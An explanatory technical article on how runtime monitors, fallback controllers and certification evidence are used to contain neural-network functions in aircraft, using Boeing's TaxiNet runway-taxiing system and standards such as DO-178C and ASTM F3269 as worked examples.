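# Safety barriers for machine-learned aircraft systems: runtime monitors, independent checks and the evidence behind them

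## What is a safety barrier, and why do learned aircraft functions need new ones?

A safety barrier is a measure that prevents a hazard or keeps it from becoming an accident. Aircraft have many, such as a second hydraulic system, a stall warning, a checklist, and a pilot who corrects the aircraft when it drifts. Engineers have recently begun to build aircraft functions whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written instructions. These functions rely on a learned component, usually a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Such networks can find a runway in a camera image or choose a manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft. Nobody can specify in advance everything a learned component should do, or test it on every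 input it will receive. Designers therefore put automatic barriers around it, and regulators have to judge whether those barriers can be trusted.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

Keeping an aircraft on the runway centreline while it taxis is a small task that shows most of the problem. Boeing built an experimental system for this, TaxiNet, under a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between its nose and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

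*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of the system in a flight simulator. Each 30-second run began between 6 am and 6 pm, in weather from clear to stormy, with the aircraft up to 8 m to the side of the centreline and pointing up to 30° away from it. The aircraft then had ten seconds to come within 1.5 m of the centreline and had to stay there. In more than 4,000 runs, the original version managed this 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

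The failures had ordinary causes, such as early-morning light that was too dim. On clear afternoons the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture, and the erratic steering stopped when the testers turned off shadow rendering. The aircraft also veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where a second runway crosses it and interrupts its markings. When the testers repeated the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates, every case met the requirement, so the wrong estimates had caused all the failures and the steering logic was sound.

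TaxiNet is an old prototype, so those percentages are not a guide to the state of the art, but researchers have kept using its task as a test case. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) studies a similar function on an unmanned aircraft, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses centreline tracking with a small wheeled robot instead of an aeroplane.

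### The bow tie

Safety engineers often lay out their barriers in a bow-tie diagram. *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures*, by Denney, Pai and Whiteside, describes the bow ties that helped NASA obtain US approval to fly several small drones beyond their pilots' sight. Each diagram starts from a hazard, an activity or condition that could cause harm. The knot of the bow tie is the top event, the point at which control over the hazard fails. Threats, the possible causes of the top event, are on the left, and consequences, the actual harm, are on the right. Prevention barriers stand between the threats and the top event, and recovery barriers stand between the top event and the consequences.

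For the taxiing aircraft, the hazard is a heavy machine rolling along under automatic steering. The top event is that it strays beyond its permitted offset. The threats on the left are dim light, the aircraft's own shadow, the runway crossing, and ordinary failures such as a broken camera or a steering fault. The worst consequence on the right is a runway excursion, in which a wheel leaves the pavement. Asaadi and colleagues distinguish the top event from the consequence in different terms, treating keeping within 2 m of the centreline as a matter of reliability and not veering off the side as a matter of safety.

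On the left of the bow-tie, a check could prevent the system from being engaged before sunrise, a monitor could reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong, and a second source of position, such as satellite navigation, could reveal a bad estimate. On the right, once the aircraft has strayed, an automatic brake or a pilot could stop it. Each barrier has its own weaknesses, which bow-tie users call escalation factors. For example, if the monitor is itself a network and its training images also lack shadows, the shadow may cause both the monitor and the component it guards to fail.

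The SafeTeam Consortium's *Bow-Tie Analysis and Alternative Risk Assessment Frameworks* (2025) reports on a workshop where 21 members of a European aviation project tried bow ties on highly automated functions and judged them unsuitable because they depict straight chains of cause and effect. In the taxiing example, a bad estimate turns the aircraft's nose, which changes the next image and may lead to a worse estimate. The bow tie's left-to-right arrows don't show this loop. The diagram is still useful for showing where the barriers are, but calculating risk also requires a model of the aircraft's motion.

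### Barriers that need a person

The pilot and the automatic brake in the example occupy the same place in the diagram, but the reasons for trusting them differ. A human-reliant barrier works only if somebody notices a problem and acts. An assurance-reliant barrier acts by itself, so confidence in it has to come from evidence about the mechanism. The same brake is human-reliant when a pilot has to apply it and assurance-reliant when a monitor triggers it automatically.

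Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance on system safety for large aeroplanes, a manufacturer that relies on crew action has to verify that the aircraft gives the necessary indication, that the crew will recognise it, and that they have a reasonable prospect of acting correctly in time. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If the indication is recognisable and the workload bearable, the analysis may assume that the crew takes the action. The safety calculation therefore treats a barrier that relies on people as successful or gives it no credit, so it matters whether the crew has enough time to act.

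A pilot may have only a few seconds to respond to a wrong estimate on the runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s (about 10 knots), with a sideways speed equal to the forward speed times the sine of the heading error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats an offset of more than 8 m as an error state. If a wrong estimate holds the heading steady at 10° off the line, the aircraft covers the 6.5 m between Boeing's limit and the 8 m mark in about 7.5 seconds. At 30° off the line, it takes 2.6 seconds. If the aircraft is taxiing at 30 knots, a 10° error leaves 2.4 seconds. In that time a pilot has to see the drift, decide that the automation is at fault and not just correcting, take over, and steer or brake.

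An alert pilot with hands near the controls might respond within seven seconds, but automation tends to leave pilots less ready to act. The SafeTeam Consortium notes that risk assessments still count the human as the primary barrier, even though automation moves people from active control to passive oversight, which affects their awareness and response time. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, criticizes current automation for handing difficult situations to the pilot without warning. A remote pilot is at a further disadvantage, because the view arrives late over a radio link and the pilot cannot feel the aircraft turn. The function that Asaadi and colleagues studied has to taxi without any pilot input, so the right-hand side of its bow-tie diagram has no human barrier. An automatic barrier has to take the pilot's place, and its effectiveness cannot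 be assumed as the pilot's was.

### How aviation justifies an ordinary system

Under the established method, engineers first judge how bad a failure would be. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five severity classes and allows each a certain average probability per flight hour. When an aircraft leaves the pavement, the severity depends heavily on its speed. CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), an agreement among the Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities, sets a minimum class for each speed range, though other effects can raise the class. The severity class also determines the development assurance level, a grade from A to E for how rigorously engineers must develop the function.

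| Severity class | Typical effect | Probability allowed per flight hour | Development assurance level | Speed on leaving the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A | Above 60 knots |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B | Above 30 and up to 60 knots |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C | Up to 30 knots |
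| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | About 10⁻³ or less; no calculation required | D | |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | |

An excursion at 10 knots is therefore at least a major failure condition. These rules cover large transport aeroplanes, so for a Cessna the class is only a useful comparison. When a failure can happen in only one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight, which here means about one excursion in 100,000 flights. Of the retrained versions of TaxiNet for which Fremont and colleagues give an excursion rate, the best still left the runway in 0.6% of its runs. They deliberately chose awkward starting positions, so 0.6% is not an estimate of the rate in service. But if one flight in a hundred included a 30-second stretch like those runs, there would be about six excursions per 100,000 flights, six times the limit.

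No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. CATA also does not let manufacturers take credit in the failure analysis for systems that warn the crew of a runway overrun, although European rules require aircraft to carry such systems as a safety net.

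Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out or break. They don't suit design mistakes, which are present in every copy from the first day and take effect whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers used to find design mistakes by exhaustive testing, and they still can for simple systems. The FAA accepts that complex systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively, so it relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

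The usual guideline for software is DO-178C, which is built around traceability. Developers refine what the aircraft must do into software requirements, then into more detailed requirements, then into code, and record the links at each step. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and tests. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe defines a program as correct if, whenever the stated initial conditions hold and the program runs, it finishes in a state where the stated requirement holds. He calls a requirement precise enough for this definition an actionable specification. For the most critical software, testers must also make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each possible outcome. This tends to expose code that no requirement explains, because no requirements-based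 test reaches it.

TaxiNet's controller would go through this process easily. In the 2021 Cessna study, the steering angle is −0.74 times the offset minus 0.44 times the heading error. For an offset of 2 and a heading error of 0, the code should return −1.48, and anyone can check whether it does.

### Where a neural network breaks the chain

The first problem is the specification. An engineer can require the network to report the aircraft's true offset from the centreline, but nobody can write the rule that connects pixels to that offset for every runway surface, sun angle and tyre mark. Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, other than many gigabytes of pictures, and a centreline half hidden by a crossing runway is no easier to specify. A tester knows the right answer for a stored test image, but has no stated requirement from which to derive one for the images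 in between, which the aircraft will meet in operation.

The next link, from requirement to code, is also missing. The network that Asaadi and colleagues describe has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Engineers could trace the short program that multiplies and adds these parameters in the normal way, but the network's behaviour depends on their values. No reviewer can point to the parameters that implement "disregard the aircraft's own shadow", because no developer wrote such a requirement and the training procedure did not work from one. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a network with just 32 internal units that steers the same kind of Cessna. Its small size makes mathematical analysis far easier, but its parameters are just as untraceable. Test coverage is of little help either. Goodloe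 remarks that it is not difficult to find inputs that activate every unit of a network, and that testers learn very little from doing so.

That leaves the data, and in Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm". The TaxiNet retraining supports him and was almost a controlled experiment, because Fremont and colleagues kept the size of the training set and all the training settings the same and changed only the images. The share of runs that met the requirement rose from 55% to 83%, and excursions fell from 9.1% to 0.6%. The poor performance in the early morning disappeared, but the failure at the runway crossing remained. In conventional software, a change that large would have left altered requirements and code for reviewers to examine, whereas here they would have had only new images and new weights.

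Developers test networks on images kept out of training, but Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that this is not enough to establish safety. A good score on a finite test set does not reveal whether the network has learned the geometry of the runway or some other feature that happens to appear with it in the images. Even for ordinary code, DO-178C does not accept testing alone. More flying hours would not solve the problem, because showing that failures are as rare as the targets require would take far more hours than any test programme can fly.

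Some learned components do have specifications, so this argument doesn't apply equally to all of them. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an aircraft which way to turn or climb. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can state what a learned version must do and check it. The problem is worst in perception, where the only specification is a large set of examples and no conventional program does the job as well. Even there, engineers may still be able to state a requirement for the aircraft, such as staying within 1.5 m of a centreline, although nobody can specify what a centreline looks like in pixels. A barrier can enforce that limit without any account of how the network works, provided it has another way to measure the aircraft's position.

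### The operational design domain

Developers cannot describe how a network behaves under all conditions, so they state the conditions for which they design it. These conditions, which include limits on environment, place and time of day, are called the operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to automated cars and gives the version that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted. Any claim of safety applies only within the ODD. EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

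Writing an ODD is harder than it sounds. Car developers usually build the ODD from driving scenarios. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai et al., 2023) proposes building it from parameters of the data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, separates the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the learned part, and notes that developers have no further guidance on how to define either. For the taxiing aircraft, the operational domain might be this runway, in daylight, at 5 m/s, with rain below a certain rate. The ODD has to describe images, perhaps by their brightness, their contrast and how much of the centreline is visible. Conditions that seem safe in the operational domain can still make the images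 harder to interpret. A clear afternoon sounds like the safest condition, but it puts the shadow in the image.

Dario and colleagues point out that a component may perform worse outside its ODD without causing any safety problem, and that an ODD check can miss failures inside it. TaxiNet's failures were of the second kind, since Fremont and colleagues found all of them while searching only what they took to be the system's normal operating range. Refusing to engage the system outside its stated conditions is worthwhile, but it would have prevented none of these failures unless someone had already known to exclude shadows and crossings.

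### Detect, decide, recover

Like the attentive pilot, an automatic barrier around a learned component has to detect that something is wrong, decide whether that justifies taking over, and return the aircraft to a safe state before the safety margin runs out. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for an architecture that puts such a barrier around an untrusted component. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) is part of a parallel effort to write learning-assurance rules for the component itself.

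All three jobs have to fit into the same limited time. If the Cessna is again moving at 5 m/s and recovers by braking at a gentle 1 m/s², it rolls another 12.5 m before it stops. At a heading error of 10° it drifts 2.2 m sideways while braking, which leaves 4.3 m of the 6.5 m margin, or about five seconds, for detecting and deciding. At 30° it drifts 6.25 m, which leaves a tenth of a second. Braking three times as hard extends that to a little under two seconds. The small network in the 2020 stress-testing study receives one image per second, so a monitor that waits for three suspicious images in a row, to avoid stopping for a passing glitch, takes two seconds after the first one. For large heading errors, a barrier that acts only once the aircraft has crossed the 1.5 m limit is too late. It has to catch the bad estimate earlier, on the left-hand side of the bow tie.

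Each job needs different evidence. For detection, developers need to measure what share of the dangerous estimates the monitor catches in the conditions that produce them. This evidence is the hardest to get, particularly if the monitor has itself learned from data. Valentin and colleagues list three places where EASA expects monitoring: the network's input, its output, and its internal representation of the scene.

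The decision is easier to handle. Rushby argues for monitors because checking is much easier than doing, and because a simple monitor can have explicit requirements, so a rule such as "brake if the two position sources differ by more than a metre" can go through DO-178C like any other code. Developers still have to show that the threshold is neither too high nor too low because, as he warns, false alarms are dangerous as well as a nuisance.

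For recovery, developers can draw on the long record of conventional equipment such as brakes, but they must also show that the aircraft is safe where it ends up. An aircraft that has stopped on an active runway faces a new hazard if another is on final approach. The evidence for all three jobs must also hold in the same circumstances that cause the network to fail. The FAA asks designers to prevent any single event from disabling both a system and its safeguard. A monitor that uses the same wing camera as the network does not do this if dirt on the lens can disable both.

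## How does runtime assurance contain a component that cannot be trusted?

Runtime assurance lets an untrusted component control the aircraft only while a trusted fallback could still take over safely. The safety argument depends on the fallback, the monitor that triggers it, and the timing of the switch.

### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The pattern predates the neural networks it is now used to contain. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to 1998, when Seto and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture for safely upgrading control systems while they run. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the motto "using simplicity to control complexity". In this design, a simple, thoroughly verified controller protects a complicated one that performs better. Clark and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory called it run time assurance in 2013.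 In 2015, Schierman and colleagues extended the design to several fallbacks and several layers of control, from stabilising one aircraft to planning the missions of a fleet.

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for drones based on this pattern in 2017. The 2021 revision, F3269-21, is called *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. It is still meant mainly for drones, but it drops "unmanned" from the title and allows for aircraft with people on board. The standard sets out which parts a system needs and what each must do, and leaves the engineering to the designer.

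### The parts of the pattern

F3269-21 calls the untrusted part the complex function. It can be any hardware or software not developed to accepted aviation practice, such as a neural network or an automotive computer. Four trusted parts surround it, and developers must build each to the level of assurance that the safety assessment requires.

The input manager ensures that the other trusted parts receive reliable data. It discards malformed messages and impossible values. For example, a compass heading stored as a 32-bit integer could be in the billions, but only values from 0 to 360 make sense. The input manager also compares independent measurements with a model of how they should change together. If the measured wheel speed is 10 m/s but the satellite position does not change, one of the measurements is wrong.

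The runtime monitor then compares the aircraft's behaviour, the component's output, or both, with a trigger threshold. The threshold lies inside the predefined bounds, which are limits the aircraft must never cross. The system is designed to handle threshold crossings as normal events, but if the aircraft crosses the bounds, runtime assurance has failed. If several monitors disagree, an arbitrator must settle on one recommendation.

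Only the monitor controls the switch, which must connect the aircraft to exactly one source of commands at all times, either the untrusted component or the recovery function. The recovery function may use only trusted data, and its output must be ready the instant the monitor selects it. If a successful recovery brings the aircraft back inside the threshold, the monitor can return control to the component. If the aircraft can't come back inside, the recovery function keeps control in the region between the threshold and the bounds.

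Designers also have to work out where this protection exists. For each recovery function they determine the set of operating points at which it demonstrably keeps the aircraft safe, and for each monitor the set at which it demonstrably detects misbehaviour. Writing these sets as R₁, R₂ and so on for the recovery functions and M₁, M₂ and so on for the monitors, the coverage is

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

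Suppose braking works on dry and wet pavement but not on ice, and a satellite-based monitor works everywhere except beside the terminal. Coverage then excludes icy pavement and the area beside the terminal, and the standard forbids using the system in either place. The formula is slightly too permissive because it counts any point that has some monitor and some recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues state the stronger condition that the monitor must be able to trigger a recovery function suited to that point. Neither version accounts for time, so a point may count as covered even if its fallback would act too late.

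### When to switch

Timing depends on the aircraft's state, meaning its position, heading, speed and anything else needed to predict its motion. Some states are unsafe in themselves, such as having a wheel off the pavement. The system must also avoid states that lead unavoidably to unsafe ones. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer brake in time.

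The monitor therefore has to guard a smaller set. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, define a set of states R as recoverable if it meets two conditions:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- From every state in R, one step under the recovery function leads to another state in R.

The monitor applies a switching rule before each step. It predicts the state to which the untrusted command would take the aircraft. If that state is in R, the command goes through. Otherwise, the recovery function acts. An aircraft that starts in R therefore never leaves it, because the monitor admits an untrusted command only if it keeps the aircraft in R, and the recovery function keeps it there by definition. The proof assumes nothing about the component, so it holds even if the component issues random commands.

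Before letting an untrusted command through, the monitor should check that the recovery function could still keep the aircraft safe at the end of the next step. Simulating the untrusted controller for a few seconds and switching only if the simulation reaches an unsafe state can fail, as Miller and colleagues show with a three-state example. The untrusted command leads from the starting state to a middle state that is not itself unsafe, but from there both the untrusted controller and the recovery function lead to a crash. A monitor that simulates one step ahead detects no unsafe state and lets the command through. Simulating further ahead doesn't solve the problem, because the path from the middle state to the crash can always be longer than the simulation.

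The correct rule can block an untrusted controller even when it would have done no harm. In a variation on the example, the controller would have returned safely from the middle state, and only the recovery function would have crashed the aircraft from there. The rule still forbids entering that state, so the aircraft stays on its fallback forever. A weak recovery function makes R small, which leads to frequent interventions.

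### Computing the recoverable set

Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can reach, and engineers can run it backwards from the unsafe states to find R. They start with every safe state and remove those from which one step of the recovery function leads to an unsafe state. They then remove those from which one step leads to a state already removed, and repeat this until a pass removes nothing.

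For example, an aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s might drift towards the pavement edge at 0.5 m/s until it stops. Its recovery function is braking, which slows it by 2.5 m/s every second. With one-second steps, the first pass removes every moving state less than 0.5 m from the edge, because the aircraft would cross the edge within a second. The second pass removes states less than 1 m from the edge if the aircraft needs at least two more seconds to stop. The passes after the fourth remove nothing, because an aircraft at 10 m/s stops in four seconds. R then contains the states at least 2 m from the edge at 10 m/s, and those at least 1 m from it at 5 m/s.

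A real aircraft has more variables, and wind and measurement error make its next state uncertain. Reachability tools handle this uncertainty by computing a region that is certain to contain every possible next state, a cautious approach that makes R smaller. The number of variables is harder to handle, and Hobbs and colleagues note that computing the set in advance can become intractable for complex systems.

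Their alternative is to leave R implicit. At each step the monitor simulates the recovery manoeuvre from the predicted next state and checks that it stays safe and ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. A single simulation takes much less computation than mapping all states, but its forecast gets less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts. It also checks the path only at sampled moments, so strictly it doesn't prove that the path is safe between them unless the designer adds a margin.

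Miller and colleagues tried a third approach, training a neural network to do the switching. They rewarded it for leaving the untrusted controller in charge and penalised any safety violation more than any amount of reward could offset. In simulated flight behind a leader aircraft, among obstacles, the learned switch left the untrusted controller in charge 86–89% of the time, compared with about 65% for a reachability method, and took under 4 milliseconds per decision instead of about 180. With a simpler vehicle and one obstacle, the learned switch left the untrusted controller in charge less often than the reachability method did, at roughly 50% of the time compared with 77%.

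The learned switch had no violations in 100 randomised runs of each scenario. That is weak evidence by aviation standards, since a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run could produce the same result. The mathematical guarantee covers only a perfectly optimal switching policy, and training does not ensure that the learned policy is optimal. The method is useful for measuring how much performance a cautious switch loses, but on an aircraft it would put another learned component in the part that the rest of the system relies on.

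### A timing example

The braking calculation left out the time needed to detect the drift and switch. Suppose the same aircraft is 3 m from the edge, detection takes 0.5 s, switching takes 0.1 s and braking takes 4 s. If the aircraft keeps drifting at 0.5 m/s for the full 4.6 s, it moves 2.3 m, so the monitor's threshold must be at least 2.3 m from the edge. The aircraft reaches that threshold after drifting 0.7 m, which takes 1.4 s.

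In general, the distance needed is the sideways speed multiplied by the sum of the detection, switching and braking times. The braking time is the forward speed divided by the deceleration. Small changes in the inputs can remove the margin.

| Change to the example | Total time | Sideways distance used | Recoverable from 3 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 s | 2.3 m | Yes |
| Detection takes 2 s | 6.1 s | 3.05 m | No |
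| Drift of 1 m/s | 4.6 s | 4.6 m | No |
| Slippery surface halves the braking | 8.6 s | 4.3 m | No |
| Taxi speed of 5 m/s | 2.6 s | 1.3 m | Yes |
| Drift shrinks as the aircraft slows | 4.6 s | 1.3 m | Yes |

Braking accounts for 2 m of the original 2.3 m. Halving the detection time would save only 12.5 cm, while halving the taxi speed would save a metre. Designers who want more margin may therefore gain more by limiting the speed than by making the monitor faster. However, a monitor that waits 2 s for a third suspicious image is slow enough to ruin the design.

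The last row shows how much the required distance depends on how the aircraft is modelled. If the drift comes from a fixed heading error, the sideways speed falls along with the forward speed, and the aircraft needs 1 m less. If a crosswind is pushing the aircraft across a wet surface, the drift may continue as it slows. A designer who can't rule that out has to use the larger figure. Any error in the monitor's position measurement adds directly to that figure, so if the measurement can be wrong by 0.5 m, the threshold moves out to 2.8 m.

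F3269-21 requires designers to make this kind of calculation for the whole chain, from the sensor's input to the end of the recovery. It permits both fixed thresholds and thresholds that change with the situation. A fixed threshold that allows for drifts of up to 1 m/s would have to be 4.6 m from the edge, so it would trip for an aircraft rolling straight 4 m from the edge. A threshold that depends on the measured drift avoids this false alarm, but the monitor then needs a drift measurement as trustworthy as its position measurement.

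### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching is abrupt, because the aircraft goes from being steered by the network to full braking in a tenth of a second. A safety filter instead passes on the component's command with the smallest change needed to keep the aircraft safe.

The usual mathematical tool is a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The method applies to systems whose motion has the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Here u is the command, f(x) describes how the state changes without any command, and g(x) describes the command's effect. In the formulation that Hobbs and colleagues give, every command must satisfy

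∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes. The function α always increases and is zero at zero. Far from the boundary, where α(h) is large, h may fall quickly. Closer in it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. The filter receives the desired command u_des and solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all available commands u that satisfy the condition

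This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve fast enough to repeat at every control step. If the desired command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the steering could set the aircraft's sideways speed directly. Let h be the distance to the edge in metres and let α(h) be 0.2h. The condition then limits the speed towards the edge to 0.2h metres per second. At 3 m the limit is 0.6 m/s, so a command of 0.5 m/s passes unchanged. At 2 m the filter reduces that command to 0.4 m/s, and at 1 m to 0.2 m/s. The aircraft keeps slowing as it nears the edge and never crosses it.

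In reality, steering changes the sideways speed only gradually. The command therefore does not appear in the rate of change of distance, so h must include speed as well. For a vehicle at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v with maximum braking a, a suitable choice is h = 2ad − v², which is negative when the vehicle can no longer stop in time. The definition of a barrier function also requires that, at every state in the safe set, some available command satisfies the condition. Finding such a function for a whole aircraft is about as hard as finding the recoverable set, so using a filter doesn't avoid the main difficulty of switching.

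Hobbs and colleagues ran both approaches on the wall problem, with a primary controller that always demanded full acceleration. The switching versions accelerated fully until the last moment and then braked fully, while the filters eased off gradually and kept a little further from the limit. A filter does not need a fallback as long as its optimisation has a solution, but Hobbs and colleagues still advise including a fallback in case there is no solution, for instance after a gust that the model left out. A filter also needs commands that it can adjust by degrees, which a simple choice between turning left and turning right does not allow.

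### Learned controllers trained behind a barrier

The proof behind the switching rule does not account for how the component acquired its behavior. That matters in practice if the barrier was already active during training. Developers often use a barrier to keep a controller from crashing during reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from rewards for good results.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation. They compared switching with filtering, using either a safe set computed in advance or a simulated recovery for each, and repeated every configuration with ten random seeds. They then tested the finished controllers with the barrier on and off. Switching with a precomputed safe set trained the best controllers.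 It intervenes only at the last moment, so the controller is exposed to more of the consequences of its own choices, while a filter steers it away from the boundary early on. This result concerns training and does not show which barrier best protects an aircraft.

Some controllers came to depend on the barrier. In two-dimensional docking, controllers trained behind a switch with simulated recovery succeeded 92% of the time with the barrier on and 34% with it off. A small penalty for each intervention during training narrowed the gap, to 73% with the barrier on and 46% with it off. In three-dimensional docking, the same penalty eliminated the gap, and the pendulum controllers never became dependent. The random seed partly determined whether a particular controller became dependent. Controllers trained without a barrier, but with penalties for breaking the safety limits, were consistently among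 the best when the barrier was off.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that benefit from this same dependence on a barrier. They choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and were tested on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor. Rewards alone could not replace the barrier, and controllers trained with it needed fewer control steps, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. They could wait longer because the barrier would catch any mistake. In a pendulum variant with a fixed waiting time, the barrier intervened on 80.6% of steps, so the conventional fallback was controlling the pendulum most of the time.

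These are small simulated problems with an exactly known state, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for aircraft, but the mechanism does apply to them. If a component has learned to rely on its barrier, the barrier is no longer a second line of defence for rare errors, and testing with the barrier on shows little about how often the component would fail alone. Developers need to measure failure rates with and without the barrier to calculate what it contributes.

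### Older aircraft patterns, and where learned components strain them

Aircraft designers have long combined functions with monitors and backups. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) ask whether patterns from a 1996 industry guideline still work when the main function is a neural network.

In the active-monitor parallel design, a monitor runs beside the main function and disconnects it, or marks its output as invalid, when the output is wrong. This suits functions that the aircraft can do without for a while. In the backup parallel design, a second function takes over to maintain the service, but the main function must first detect its own failure, stop, and alert the backup. That requirement is reasonable for a computer that crashes, but Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned functions can diagnose their own errors. For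 example, a network that misreads a shadow still outputs a position. The basic form of runtime assurance combines the two designs, using a monitor to detect the error and a backup to take over.

The paper cites the ground-collision avoidance system on fighter aircraft as an example of the pattern working well in aviation, but raises doubts about using it when the untrusted part has learned its behaviour from data.

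One difficulty is deciding where the learned component ends. An image normally passes through ordinary software that rescales it and handles missing values before the network receives it. Feeding this software's output to the monitor too would make use of the checks it already performs, but a fault in the software can then give both the network and the monitor bad input. Developers would have to build the software to the monitor's standard or accept a monitor no more trustworthy than the component it checks. A cleaner solution is to put the safety-relevant checks in a separate trusted part, like the input manager of F3269-21, and leave only routine steps such as normalisation in the untrusted part.

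The monitor also needs a specification, which is harder to provide. For a learned controller, the specification can be the switching rule, provided the monitor has the aircraft's true state. Hamilton and colleagues gave their barriers that information. When the learned component estimates the state, the monitor can't determine whether the aircraft is in the recoverable set, because the aircraft's position is itself in doubt. An estimate of "2 m left of the centreline" looks ordinary whether it is right or wrong. Many monitors that check for unfamiliar images are themselves learned, and no one can specify in advance which familiar-looking images will make the network fail. Without another source of position, the formal guarantee does not apply to perception.

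Even a carefully developed monitor may depend on weaker evidence. For example, engineers may find that the network performs badly when the sun is low and set the monitor to switch to the backup then. They learn this from tests made while developing the network, usually under a less demanding process than the monitor's. Fenn and colleagues point out that the switching behaviour can itself be a safety property, so a mistake about when the network performs badly makes the barrier faulty. They also doubt that a monitor can detect every failure of a learned function in all operating conditions, which current rules require before the function can have a lower assurance level.

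Some newer patterns try to repair the output rather than switch away from it. Value overriding replaces an estimate with a worst-case value when the network reports high uncertainty, which fails if the network is confidently wrong. Another pattern enlarges the box that a vision network draws around an obstacle, so that the box is sure to contain the whole object. This can't help if the network misses the obstacle, because there is no box to enlarge. A third pattern sends inputs on which the network is known to be weak to a conventional version of the same function. That version must then be good enough to do the whole job, so designers need another reason to use the network. For one collision-avoidance system, the reason was that networks use much less memory and power than lookup tables, which is a good engineering reason but not a safety benefit.

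Monitors and fallbacks can themselves fail, and as more are added, the logic that chooses between them can become as hard to verify as the original component. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller would meet the requirements, and F3269-21 says designers should not use it to make up for a poorly designed component.

### Is there always a safe fallback?

Every guarantee so far holds only if the recovery function can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Braking made this easy in the taxiing example because a stopped aircraft drifts no further, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. A helicopter or other vertical-landing aircraft may be able to come to rest in a safe place. For fixed-wing aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a loiter circle, a closed path that the aircraft can repeat. The circle meets the mathematical definition only while the airspace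 stays clear and the fuel lasts, so in practice it gives a pilot or another system more time to land the aircraft.

For small drones, the fallback can be to sacrifice the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center design for low-altitude cargo flights over unpopulated land. If the drone leaves its permitted area, the barrier terminates the flight so that the drone can't reach people. This counts as recovery only because the drone carries no passengers and the hazard is harm to people on the ground.

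A recovery manoeuvre can also be unavailable or dangerous in some situations. The automatic pull-up on the F-16, for example, must not engage during aerial refuelling or when the aircraft is too slow. Two fallbacks may conflict, as when the manoeuvre that avoids the ground takes the aircraft out of its permitted area. A modular system deals with the most urgent threat first and may let the other violation happen. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop and verify.

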